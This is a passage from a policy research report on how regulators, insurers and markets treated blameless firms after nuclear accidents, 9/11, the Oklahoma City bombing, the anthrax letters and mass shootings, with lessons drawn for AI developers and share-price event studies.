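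Some projects did fairly well under the new rules. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, mentions St. Lucie 2 in Florida. The plant took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, although it was half-built when the Three Mile Island accident happened. A chart in Pielke's essay shows that the average for the most troubled stretch of American plants reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

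The cost to utilities that had no part in the Three Mile Island accident therefore depended heavily on how far along their reactors were. A utility that had finished its reactor in 1978 paid for retrofits and extra inspections, while one that was halfway through construction might have to tear out finished work and pay interest for years longer.

### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of Unit 4 during a test for which they had turned off its safety systems. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months. United Nations agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people might eventually die as a result. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, 3,110 square kilometers were too contaminated to live in.

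The countries nearest Chernobyl did not give up nuclear power after the disaster. The Soviet authorities kept the plant's other three reactors in service, and the last of them ran until December 2000. Governments upgraded other reactors of the same type. The Kennan Institute notes that Ukraine came to rely on nuclear plants for more than half of its electricity. Italy, which was more than a thousand kilometers away and used different reactor designs, voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and shut its last reactors in 1990.

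The Chernobyl accident changed votes in Sweden. Mehic (2020), in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, compared municipalities where much more radioactive cesium fell with those where less did. The anti-nuclear Green Party entered parliament in 1988, and voters in high-fallout areas were more likely to support it, even after Mehic adjusted for local attitudes to nuclear power before the accident.

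American operators pointed out that their reactors had a different design from Chernobyl's and strong containment buildings, but a poll in May 1986 found 78 percent of respondents opposed to building more plants. Largely because of Chernobyl, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to cooperate on evacuation planning for Seabrook, a plant just across the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC changed its rules so that his refusal would not block the plant. The new "realism rule" assumed that any government would help in a real emergency. The NRC licensed Seabrook, which had cost over $6 billion, in 1990.

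*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) estimates Chernobyl's effect across the 34 countries that have had nuclear plants by comparing the yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors before and after the accident. The first comparison allows only for fixed differences between countries, the second also accounts for national income per person, and the third gives each country its own long-run trend. An estimate of −1 in the table means the average country added one fewer reactor per year after Chernobyl.

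| Group | Countries | Fixed differences only | With income | With national trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| Democracies in 1985 | 15 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| Other countries | 19 | +0.01 (no clear effect) | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The estimates are large, especially for democracies, but they rest on the dates when reactors opened. Utilities had ordered most of the American plants that opened in 1985 more than a decade earlier. Because orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, openings were bound to run out in the late 1980s even without the Chernobyl accident. Makarin and colleagues note that the American fleet kept growing after Three Mile Island and stopped growing after Chernobyl. The earlier collapse in orders explains that at least as well as Chernobyl does. The comparison also cannot separate Chernobyl's effect from the effects of other changes around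 1986, including a collapse in the price of oil.

Their work on politics is more persuasive. They matched donations from fossil-fuel companies with 37,203 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, a member who received more of this money was less likely than usual to vote against nuclear power. Afterward, the same member was more likely to vote against it, mainly when the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. Companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds, so the donations may not have caused the votes. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a disaster changes policy when an organized group is ready to use it.

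The slowdown had a perverse effect on safety. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors were more likely to have accidents.

Worldwide nuclear capacity kept rising, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). Chernobyl is a good explanation for Italy's exit from nuclear power but a poor one for the halt in American construction.

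### Fukushima and the German phase-out

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami over the defenses of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water disabled the backup power, and three reactors melted down. The earthquake and tsunami left about 18,000 people dead or missing, while radiation killed very few, if any. The evacuation did far more harm than the radiation, and Fukushima Prefecture attributes over 2,300 deaths to the strains of displacement and its aftermath.

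Within days of the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered a three-month shutdown of Germany's seven oldest reactors. The reactors were not at risk from tsunamis, and their owners had no part in the accident. That summer, parliament permanently closed those seven and an eighth, and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022.

The German government could move this fast because a 2002 law had already scheduled the end of nuclear power. Merkel's coalition had postponed the reactor closures by an average of twelve years only a few months before Fukushima. The accident therefore explains the timing of Germany's exit better than the decision to exit.

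The owners sued and recovered part of their losses. Courts found that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it ordered RWE's Biblis plant to close under the moratorium. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the government owed companies compensation for money they had invested in reliance on the 2010 extension, and for electricity that the 2002 law had allowed some of them to generate but that they no longer had time to generate. The companies got nothing for losing the extension itself, meaning the extra years it had granted.

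In 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.43 billion, of which about €1.43 billion went to Vattenfall, €880 million to RWE, €80 million to EnBW and €43 million to E.ON. Press reports had put the industry's claims as high as €19 billion. The owners could win this much because a statute had entitled them to generate specific amounts of electricity. An AI developer with no license and no guaranteed period of operation would probably have a weaker case for compensation.

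Burning more fossil fuel in place of the closed reactors also cost German society an estimated three to eight billion euros a year, mostly through air pollution, according to research by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that Makarin and colleagues cite. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Japan's shutdown and the Onagawa plant

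Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and by May 2012 none of them was running. Operators had to stop each reactor for regular inspections, and after the accident the national government and local leaders would not agree to restarts, though no law ordered a general closure. Two reactors ran for about a year from mid-2012. A new regulator issued stricter standards in 2013, and the next reactor restarted only in August 2015. In the meantime the utilities bought expensive imported fuel, and their share prices fell.

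One of them was Tohoku Electric, whose Onagawa plant stood closer to the epicenter than Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami there reached about 13 meters, but the company had built the plant on ground nearly 15 meters above the sea, after its engineers argued over how high earlier waves had come. The earthquake lowered that ground by about a meter, but the main site stayed above the water. All three reactors shut down safely, and several hundred people who had lost their homes took shelter in the plant's gymnasium.

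Onagawa then produced no electricity for more than thirteen years. To meet the new standards, Tohoku Electric raised the sea wall to 29 meters above sea level and spent about 570 billion yen, nearly $4 billion, on safety work. The regulator approved Unit 2 in February 2020, the prefecture's governor consented that November, and the company restarted the reactor in October 2024. The company decided to scrap Unit 1, the oldest reactor.

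The earthquake caused a fire in one of Onagawa's turbine buildings and left only one of its five outside power lines working, so a regulator could reasonably want to examine the plant again. But other Japanese plants that the tsunami never touched also stayed closed for years, so most of the delay at Onagawa was probably due to the accident at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant.

Financially, losing thirteen years of profit is close to losing a plant permanently. If a plant would earn the same profit every year indefinitely, and its owner discounts future income at 10 percent a year, losing the first 13.6 years of profit removes about 73 percent of the plant's value, not counting any spending on sea walls.

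Tohoku Electric's caution still saved it a great deal. TEPCO lost its plant, and the state took control of the company in 2012. By 2023 the official estimate for compensation, cleanup and decommissioning had passed 23 trillion yen, about forty times what Tohoku Electric spent on safety work at Onagawa. Building on higher ground spared Tohoku Electric *D*, the culprit's extra loss in the model, but did not reduce *L*. TEPCO has not borne all of *D*, because the government has kept it in business and helped to finance the bill.

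Regulators and local leaders made some distinctions among blameless operators, though more by technology than by safety record. The first reactors to restart, from 2015 onward, were pressurized-water reactors, a different type from the boiling-water reactors that melted down at Fukushima. No boiling-water reactor restarted until Onagawa's Unit 2 in 2024. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, waited about nine years longer than the first company to restart because it used the same type of reactor as TEPCO.

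### Countries that kept building

The German and Japanese responses were unusual. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2020) describes political opposition to nuclear power in many wealthy countries while companies around the world were building more than sixty reactors. China stopped approving new plants just after Fukushima and resumed in late 2012. In February 2012 the NRC authorized two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia over the objection of its chairman, who wanted a binding commitment to apply the lessons of Fukushima.

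American opinion also moved less after Fukushima than the Gallup polls cited by Makarin and colleagues suggest. Gallup found 57 percent support for nuclear power both shortly before the accident and a year after it. Most of the decline they cite, from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016, came later, when gas was cheap and fewer people worried about energy supplies.

### The return of nuclear power

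Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, has closed twice and been given a reprieve each time. It was down for refueling when the accident happened, and its owner could not restart it until 1985. It then supplied more than 800,000 homes. In 2019 a later owner shut it down, 15 years before its license expired, because it was losing money. Physics Today lists low gas prices and weak growth in demand among the reasons American plants were closing in those years.

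Demand has since risen sharply, partly because of AI. Floodlight's *Nuclear power could solve US electricity needs. But at what cost?* reports that in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy all the power from Three Mile Island's Unit 1 for 20 years if its owner reopened it. A closed plant in Michigan attracted $3.1 billion in public subsidies for a restart.

Japan's nuclear recovery now includes TEPCO, the company responsible for the Fukushima disaster. In January 2026 it restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, its first since the disaster. In 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law, and Gallup measured American support for nuclear power at 61 percent, almost back to its 2010 level. Isachenkov (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, links the latest turn toward nuclear power to fears about energy supply. Weibezahn (2026) likewise points to the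 wars in Ukraine and Iran, but notes that nuclear power's place in the European Union's list of sustainable investments is still contested.

According to Hinderstein (2026), Chernobyl showed that "a nuclear accident anytime is a nuclear accident for all time." The memory has lasted, but it influenced policy less once electricity became scarce. This helps operators only a little, because the recovery took about fifteen years in Japan and more than forty in the United States, and German reactors remain closed. Reactors are also expensive to build even when the public accepts them. The two at Vogtle took 15 years and cost $35 billion, and much of the revival in the United States and Japan has consisted of reopening existing plants.

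### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All three disasters were accidents, with no attacker to share the blame, so governments may treat blameless AI developers less severely after a catastrophe caused by misuse than they treated the nuclear industry.

Reactors also cannot be moved. New York could block Shoreham because the plant stood on Long Island and needed local police for its evacuation plan. A developer can train a model in one country and sell access in another, and no governor can stop people from running an open-weight model at home. Data centers are much more like reactors. They need land, power and permits, so opponents could use local approvals against them, much as New York did with Shoreham.

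Nuclear power was easy to stop because it was already a licensed industry. The NRC paused licensing without waiting for Congress, and Japanese governors needed only to withhold their consent. A government with no licensing system for AI would have to create one or adapt some other legal power, and developers could lobby during the delay. The German settlement shows that licensing can also protect firms, by giving them something definite to claim compensation for when the state reverses its policy.

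Germany and Japan replaced nuclear power partly by burning more coal and gas, which was more expensive and harmed people's health but kept electricity available. The sellers of those fuels had an interest in keeping reactors closed. Companies that have built their work around AI would have no equivalent substitute if governments halted the whole industry, so many of them would resist. They could manage far more easily without one developer's products. Governments are therefore more likely to penalize only the developer responsible, rather than shut down the whole industry, than they were in the nuclear case.

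Reactors run for 40 years or more, and most American utilities could absorb the NRC's 17-month licensing pause. A frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in that time if rivals abroad keep releasing better ones, so even a moratorium that short could seriously damage an AI company.

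## Aviation after 9/11 and other industries whose products were used in attacks

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and crashed two into the World Trade Center, one into the Pentagon and one in a Pennsylvania field, killing nearly 3,000 people. The American government grounded every airline for two days and then spent billions of dollars keeping them in business. The attacks resemble the misuse of an AI system more closely than a reactor accident does, because the attackers used a lawful product as a weapon.

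### The grounding and the rescue

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American air travel, closed the country's airspace on the morning of the attacks. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, notes in *Aviation Assistance* (2004) that most of it reopened on the morning of September 13. Reagan National, the airport closest to the Pentagon, began to reopen only on October 4. That hurt US Airways, which relied on the airport heavily. US Airways had lost no plane to the hijackers, but it filed for bankruptcy in August 2002, four months before United, which had lost two. (It was already in poor shape before the attacks.)

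Congress passed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) in a single day, September 21. In his *Statement on Signing the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001), President George W. Bush promised that the terrorists would not "shut down our vital businesses". The act offered the airlines cash, loan guarantees and protection from lawsuits.

The cash aid came to $5 billion and covered losses between September 11 and the end of the year. The Department of Transportation compared each airline's actual results with its forecasts from before the attacks and excluded anything unrelated to the attacks. It then paid the smaller of that loss and the airline's share of the fund. A passenger airline's share depended on how many seats it flew, and how far, in August 2001. Fault was not a factor, so American and United, whose planes the hijackers had taken,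 qualified on the same terms as the other airlines. According to GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003), the fourteen major carriers claimed $5.6 billion and recovered about 73 percent of it. Eight of them recovered everything they were allowed to claim.

The loan guarantees were harder to get. Congress authorized up to $10 billion, but the new federal Air Transportation Stabilization Board was selective about applicants. Its log, *Recent Activity*, lists only six airlines that completed guaranteed loans, with guarantees totaling about $1.6 billion. The board refused United in 2002 and again in 2004. It also refused several small carriers, including Vanguard and National, which both stopped flying in 2002. Airlines that got a guarantee had to freeze the pay of their best-paid staff for two years. PBS's *Aid for Airlines* reports that America West, the first to qualify, also gave the government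 the right to buy a third of its stock at $3 a share.

American and United benefited most from the protection from lawsuits. Congress limited what any airline could owe for the September 11 crashes to the insurance it already carried. It also set up a fund that paid victims and their families without requiring proof of negligence, if they gave up the right to sue. For terrorist attacks in the following 180 days, the Secretary of Transportation could cap an airline's liability to people on the ground at $100 million, and the government would be responsible for anything above that. Congress later renewed the cap for limited periods, first in its *Airline War Risk Insurance Legislation*, and the U.S. Code lets the Secretary extend it to the aircraft's maker.

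Insurers imposed costs on blameless airlines faster than any regulator did. Soon after the attacks, they generally canceled airlines' war and terrorism coverage, then offered it again with lower limits and much higher prices. GAO found that the major carriers' combined annual premiums would have risen from about $12 million to more than $700 million. The FAA responded by selling them insurance itself.

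### The state takes over security

Before the attacks, airlines and airports paid for most security and hired private contractors to do it. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) reports that the country had only about 16,200 screeners, contractors gave X-ray operators an average of only twelve hours' training, and only 5 percent of checked bags were screened.

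The *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001), which Bush signed on November 19, created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over airport screening. Both parties wanted federal control, but a disagreement over who would employ the screeners delayed the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* explains that the House wanted to allow contract staff under federal supervision. Congress ultimately gave the federal government primary responsibility, according to *Senate Report 107-293*. By the end of 2002 the TSA had hired 56,000 screeners.

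The act also let the TSA issue rules in an emergency without the usual notice and public comment, or the cost-benefit analysis that presidents normally require. The agency still had to consider whether a rule's cost was excessive for the security gained, and an oversight board could strike the rule down.

The two laws and the spending that followed divided the costs this way:

| Cost | Airlines | Passengers | Taxpayers |
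|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from September to December 2001 | The major carriers absorbed about $1.5 billion of what they had claimed | Nothing directly | $4.6 billion in grants |
| Airport security | A fee no higher than their screening costs in 2000 | $2.50 per boarding, up to $5 each way | Most of the TSA's $11.5 billion cost in 2002 and 2003 |
| Stronger cockpit doors and similar equipment | Whatever the grants left unpaid | Nothing directly | Up to $500 million in grants |
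| War and terrorism insurance | Premiums to the FAA and private insurers | Nothing directly | $68 million in refunds, and the risk on $113 billion of cover |
| Claims by September 11 victims | Their insurers paid, up to the policy limits | Nothing directly | About $7 billion through the victims' fund |

The airlines therefore handed over security screening, which they had done badly, and paid no more for it than before. In 2013 Congress voted to abolish the airlines' share of the security fee and raise the passengers' share to $5.60 each way. But a ticket fee can cost an airline money if it has to cut its fare to fill the seat.

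### How many passengers stayed away

The airlines' largest uncompensated loss was in customers. Ito and Lee (2005), in *Assessing the impact of the September 11 terrorist attacks*, measured it with monthly figures for American domestic flights from 1986 to late 2003. They predicted traffic from the season, the unemployment rate, the size of the labor force, fuel prices, the growth of low-cost airlines, and events such as the Iraq War and the SARS epidemic. They then added two terms for the attacks:

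ln(traffic) = everything above + a × (1 from September 2001 onward) + b ÷ *T*²

Traffic is the number of miles that paying passengers flew, and *T* counts months, starting at 1 in September 2001. The *b* term represents a panic that fades, falling to a quarter of its initial size in October and a ninth in November. The *a* term represents a loss that continues through the end of the data.

Ito and Lee estimated that demand for air travel suffered an initial shock of about 31 percent and a continuing loss of about 7.4 percent. The initial shock had almost disappeared by February 2002, but the continuing loss showed no sign of shrinking by November 2003. Fares also fell by about 10 percent. If passengers fly 7.4 percent fewer miles and pay 10 percent less for each, revenue falls by about a sixth. Every airline shared in that loss, including those with no hijacked plane, though the fare data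 cover only eight large carriers and exclude most low-cost ones.

Ito and Lee had only 27 months of data after the attacks and warned that they could not tell whether the loss was permanent or the recovery was just slow. *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), by the airlines' trade body IATA, nevertheless presented the research as showing a permanent reduction in traffic and fares. The damage was much milder worldwide. *Effects of Large-Scale Violent Events*, which covers 443 airlines, found that even 9/11 had only a small effect on the industry as a whole.

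People gave up flying mainly where they had an alternative. Between the year ending in June 2001 and the year ending in June 2003, the number of passengers fell by 26 percent on domestic trips under 250 miles and by 1 percent on those over 2,500 miles. The weak economy also reduced short business trips, but in the recession around the 1991 Gulf War the shortest trips fell by only 10.5 percent.

Ito and Lee's estimate combines the effects of fear of another attack and irritation at the new security checks. The distinction matters for regulatory backlash because only the checks were the government's doing. Blalock and colleagues isolated the effect of one measure, the screening of all checked bags, by comparing changes in passenger numbers at airports that had started it with changes at airports that hadn't. They could do this because airports started at different times. Kennedy Airport in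 New York, for instance, began in October 2002, and Atlanta only at the end of the year.

Kennedy might have lost passengers that autumn for some unrelated reason, so they also looked at people changing planes there, who took the same flights but didn't have to go through security again. The number of these connecting passengers did not fall. Once bag screening began, the number of passengers starting their journey at an airport fell by about 6 percent overall, by about 9 percent at the fifty busiest airports, and by about 16 percent on trips of under 500 miles from those fifty. Replacing private passenger screeners with federal ones made no clear difference.

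Blalock and colleagues estimated that the airlines lost about $1.1 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2002, or 11 percent of what the industry said it lost to the attacks in the last quarter of 2001. They also estimated that 129 people died on the roads because travelers drove instead of flying. Both figures apply the 6 percent fall to every airport for the whole quarter, although many airports began screening only in its final days, so they are better read as estimates for one full quarter with screening at every airport.

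The 6 percent estimate is uncertain. The usual margin of error runs from about 1 to 11 percent, and the comparison covers only a few months, because by January 2003 almost every airport was screening bags. The two studies are also hard to reconcile. If bag screening drove away another 6 percent of passengers around the end of 2002, Ito and Lee's gap should have nearly doubled in 2003, but it stayed about the same. Fear may have faded as the inconvenience grew, or the effect of bag screening may have been smaller or shorter than Blalock and colleagues estimated.

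A security rule can cost an industry money even when the state pays for the equipment and staff. If governments made AI developers check every customer's identity, the developers would probably lose the most business in uses where people had an easy substitute, much as airlines did on short routes.

### What the rescue did to the incentive

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026) warns that rescuing companies can lead them to expect further rescues and prepare less for bad times. It focuses mainly on the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government gave the airline industry $59 billion to keep paying its workers. It describes stock rights like those America West handed over as a partial remedy, because they make a rescue expensive for shareholders.

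In the five-firm model, a large firm stands to lose 100 from a backlash and another 50 if the attackers used its own product. Suppose it expects the government to refund 73 percent of the 100, the share of their claims that the major airlines recovered. It then counts a loss of 77 instead of 150, cuts its yearly spending on safeguards from 1.10 to 0.43, and accepts a yearly risk of 1.3 percent instead of 0.67 percent. If a liability cap also halved the 50, the firm would spend almost nothing on safeguards. Applying the 73 percent to the whole backlash loss exaggerates the airlines' relief, because their grants covered less than four months and passengers stayed away for years.

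### Fertilizer after Oklahoma City

On April 19, 1995, Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Most of his truck bomb was ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer. His accomplice, Terry Nichols, had bought it by the ton from a Kansas farm cooperative under a false name.

Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. Its best-known provisions limited prisoners' appeals, a change many members had wanted for years. The act also called for research on fertilizer. In 1998 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported that nobody had a practical additive that would stop ammonium nitrate from exploding, and it advised against requiring one.

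Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued ICI Explosives, which they said had made the fertilizer used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1998, ruling that the company could not have foreseen the bombers' crime and that the crime broke the chain of causation. An AI developer might struggle to use that defense if it had published test results showing that its model could help people build weapons.

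Congress finally passed controls on ammonium nitrate sales in December 2007, as part of a large spending bill. They required sellers and buyers to register with the Department of Homeland Security, which would check their names against a list of suspected terrorists. The department proposed detailed rules in 2011 but had still not issued final ones more than a decade later, even after an explosion of stored ammonium nitrate killed 15 people in West, Texas, in 2013.

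The delay had practical causes as well as political ones. Airport security has to cover several hundred airports, whereas fertilizer is sold through thousands of rural dealers who know most of their customers and resent the paperwork. Fertilizer companies also offered voluntary measures, such as teaching dealers to spot suspicious buyers. Ammonium nitrate escaped control even though farmers could have used other nitrogen fertilizers instead.

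### Laboratories after the anthrax letters

A week after September 11, somebody began mailing anthrax spores to journalists and, later, senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The government already kept a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, but its rules mainly covered laboratories that shipped them to one another, so a laboratory that only stored anthrax did not have to report it.

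The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law three weeks after the first death, barred certain groups from handling select agents and made it a crime to possess them without a legitimate purpose. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 went much further, requiring laboratories to register the agents they held, secure them, and submit their staff to FBI checks. Some laboratories decided that keeping the agents wasn't worth the trouble. Iowa State University had already destroyed its historic collection of anthrax strains in October 2001.

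These rules applied to thousands of scientists who had nothing to do with the letters. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's biodefense laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had official access, and registration would not have stopped him.

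In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the damage by counting papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. After the laws, more scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola, and more institutions worked together. But each paper cost about two to five times as much in federal research money as before, and scientists left anthrax and Ebola research faster than they left *Klebsiella* research.

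The rules probably caused only part of that increase. The biodefense budget of the government's main infectious disease institute rose from about $50 million in 2001 to over $1.5 billion within a few years. A field that gets thirty times as much money won't produce thirty times as many papers, especially while it is still building secure laboratories. The study shows fairly well that a field can grow under heavy rules if the state pays, but for small laboratories without large grants, the rules only added costs.

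### Guns

American gun makers have had the gentlest treatment of any industry whose products are used in attacks. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) studied state laws and found that mass shootings led to more gun bills but not to significantly more restrictions, and that Republican-controlled legislatures loosened the rules. The number of bills rose more when a shooting got more media coverage, so a lack of attention does not explain the result.

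By the end of the 1990s, more than thirty cities and counties were suing gun makers over the costs of gun crime. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against makers and dealers when somebody else commits a crime with their product. A company can still be sued if the gun was defective, if a dealer sold it to somebody obviously dangerous, or if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns.

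Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sued Remington under the exception for marketing, arguing that it had advertised its rifle in ways that broke Connecticut's consumer protection law. Remington was bankrupt by the time the company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Gun makers' immunity has otherwise held up well. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a lawsuit in which Mexico blamed American gun makers for arming its drug cartels.

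After 9/11, Congress capped the airlines' liability and had taxpayers compensate the victims. In 2005 it also protected gun makers from lawsuits, but it created no similar fund for the people the law prevents from suing.

Other countries have treated guns very differently. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Less than four weeks later, parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons by 119 votes to 1, and the government bought back those that people already owned. Australia had done much the same after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996.

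### What separates the outcomes

| Product and attack | Deaths | Time until a law restricted the product or its use | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | 10 weeks | Taxpayers, though airlines lost passengers |
| Ammonium nitrate, 1995 | 168 | More than 12 years, with no final rules | Victims |
| Dangerous pathogens, 2001 | 5 | 3 weeks after the first death | Laboratories, with help from federal grants |
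| Guns in American states | Varies | Usually no new restriction | Victims |
| Guns in New Zealand, 2019 | 51 | Under 4 weeks | Taxpayers and gun owners |

The death toll predicts almost nothing here. Five deaths from anthrax changed the law faster than 168 from a fertilizer bomb.

How essential a product is seems to affect the kind of response its industry gets more than whether it gets one. Congress considered airlines indispensable, so it paid to keep them flying and added security checks at airports rather than grounding flights until airlines could prove that flying was safe. Businesses and government offices that depend on AI would push for similar treatment, with checks on users and public money for security. But Congress rescued the industry as a whole and let individual airlines fail. A small AI developer could easily be considered too minor to save, as Vanguard Airlines was.

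Public blame predicts the government's response to an industry less well than one might expect. Airlines had paid for the screening that let the 9/11 hijackers through, so the public had a fair reason to be angry with them, but Congress treated them as casualties of a war. Most Americans blamed McVeigh rather than the fertilizer company, and people usually blame a gunman rather than the gun manufacturer. The laboratories are the exception. Nobody knew for years who had sent the anthrax letters, and without a culprit to punish, the government regulated everyone who could have sent them. That should worry AI developers, because an attacker who uses a model anonymously may be just as hard to find.

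Political organization helps explain which groups fared best. Gun owners in the United States vote on the issue and have a powerful lobby. Farmers and fertilizer dealers have allies on every agriculture committee. Microbiologists had little more than a professional society, and they got strict rules, softened by grants. The airlines are the best example of a well-organized industry. They lost control of security, which had never earned them anything, and received cash and a liability cap within eleven days of 9/11. The largest AI developers have money and lobbyists, but they don't yet have a large body of voters who, like gun owners, would punish a politician for restricting the product.

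Party control mattered most for guns, where the two American parties already held opposite views, and much less in the other cases. A divided Congress passed the aviation laws and a Republican president signed them. A Democratic Congress passed the fertilizer controls, and administrations of both parties then failed to finish them. AI policy after an attack may depend on whether the parties have split over AI by then. If they have not, the gun example is less relevant than it seems.

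The table suggests that it also matters whether officials have a convenient place to impose controls. Airline passengers all go through airports and select agents are kept in laboratories, but fertilizer is widely dispersed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check each user, much as an airport can check each passenger. An open-weight model is more like fertilizer, except that people can copy it without buying more. A crackdown could therefore fall hardest on the companies that are easiest to regulate, even if the attackers had used a model that anyone could download.

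Five cases are too few to show which of the four factors mattered, because four factors that are each either present or absent can combine in sixteen ways. The cases are also not independent. The anthrax letters arrived within weeks of September 11, and Congress might have ignored them in a quieter year. All but one of the cases are American, and they are famous partly because of what happened afterward. Attackers have driven rented trucks into crowds, but comparisons like this one seldom include those attacks, probably because so little changed for the rental companies.

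## What share prices and sales show about blameless competitors

The reactor closures in Germany and Japan showed that companies can suffer for a disaster they didn't cause, but it is harder to say how much. Share prices offer one measure, because they fall within hours when investors expect new rules, higher insurance bills or lost customers, long before a legislature votes. After industrial accidents, the shares of blameless competitors have mostly fallen by a few percent, a small fraction of the culprit's loss, and some have risen. After September 11, the shares of other airlines lost about as much as those of the two whose planes were hijacked.

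### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return after an event with the return that the wider market would have predicted:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The return is the percentage gain or loss over a day, week or month. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from an ordinary period before the event. *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011), for example, used 200 trading days ending 21 days before the event.

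Suppose a utility has an α of 0.02 percent a day and a β of 0.8. An accident happens at another company's plant, and the next day the market falls by 1 percent and the utility's shares fall by 4 percent. The formula predicts a fall of 0.78 percent, so the abnormal return is −3.22 percent. On the second day the market rises by 0.5 percent and the utility's shares fall by 0.58 percent. The formula predicts a gain of 0.42 percent, so the abnormal return is −1 percent. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −4.22 percent, or a loss of $422 million if the utility was worth $10 billion.

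That figure is only meaningful if it is large compared with the share's usual variation. If abnormal returns typically vary by 1.2 percent a day, their total over two days varies by about 1.7 percent, so a loss of 4.22 percent stands out. Over fifty days the total varies by about 8.5 percent, and the same loss would be indistinguishable from normal variation. Short windows therefore make small effects easier to detect, but they miss anything investors learn later.

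An abnormal return also combines the size of a loss with its probability. A 3 percent fall could mean that investors are certain of losing 3 percent, or that they see a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 percent. Abnormal returns are therefore a natural estimate of *L* in the five-firm model, because *L* is also a probability-weighted average.

### Utilities after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Bowen, Castanias and Daley followed 83 American electric utilities in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983). According to Aktar's summary in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (2005), the utilities' shares had lost an average of 4 percent five weeks after the accident. Shares of those with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power lost 6.6 percent. Shares of those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor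 that melted, lost 6.9 percent, so using the same builder seems to have mattered much less than depending on nuclear power.

Hill and Schneeweis (1983) compared the monthly returns of 34 utilities that had nuclear plants with those of 30 that had none. Only the nuclear group lost significantly, in the month of the accident and the month after. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), however, found that lenders demanded a higher premium on the bonds of every electric utility, though the increase was larger for nuclear ones. The higher premium was a serious cost for companies that had to borrow for a decade to finish a reactor.

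In *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983) examined weekly share returns for 60 weeks before and after the accident and found a negligible effect on 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities. General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, had a cumulative abnormal return of −121.6 percent after a year, a figure that can fall below −100 because it is a sum of weekly percentages. But once they allowed the shares' β to change after the accident, even the owner's loss was no longer statistically significant.

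A method that cannot detect the near-bankruptcy of the plant's owner is unlikely to detect a 4 percent loss at its neighbors. Bowen and his colleagues' results therefore seem more reliable for the first weeks, while Chen and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the damage kept growing. Neither study measures the full cost of the new rules, because regulators could let utilities recover it by raising electricity prices. AI developers could not rely on the same protection, since no regulator guarantees them a return.

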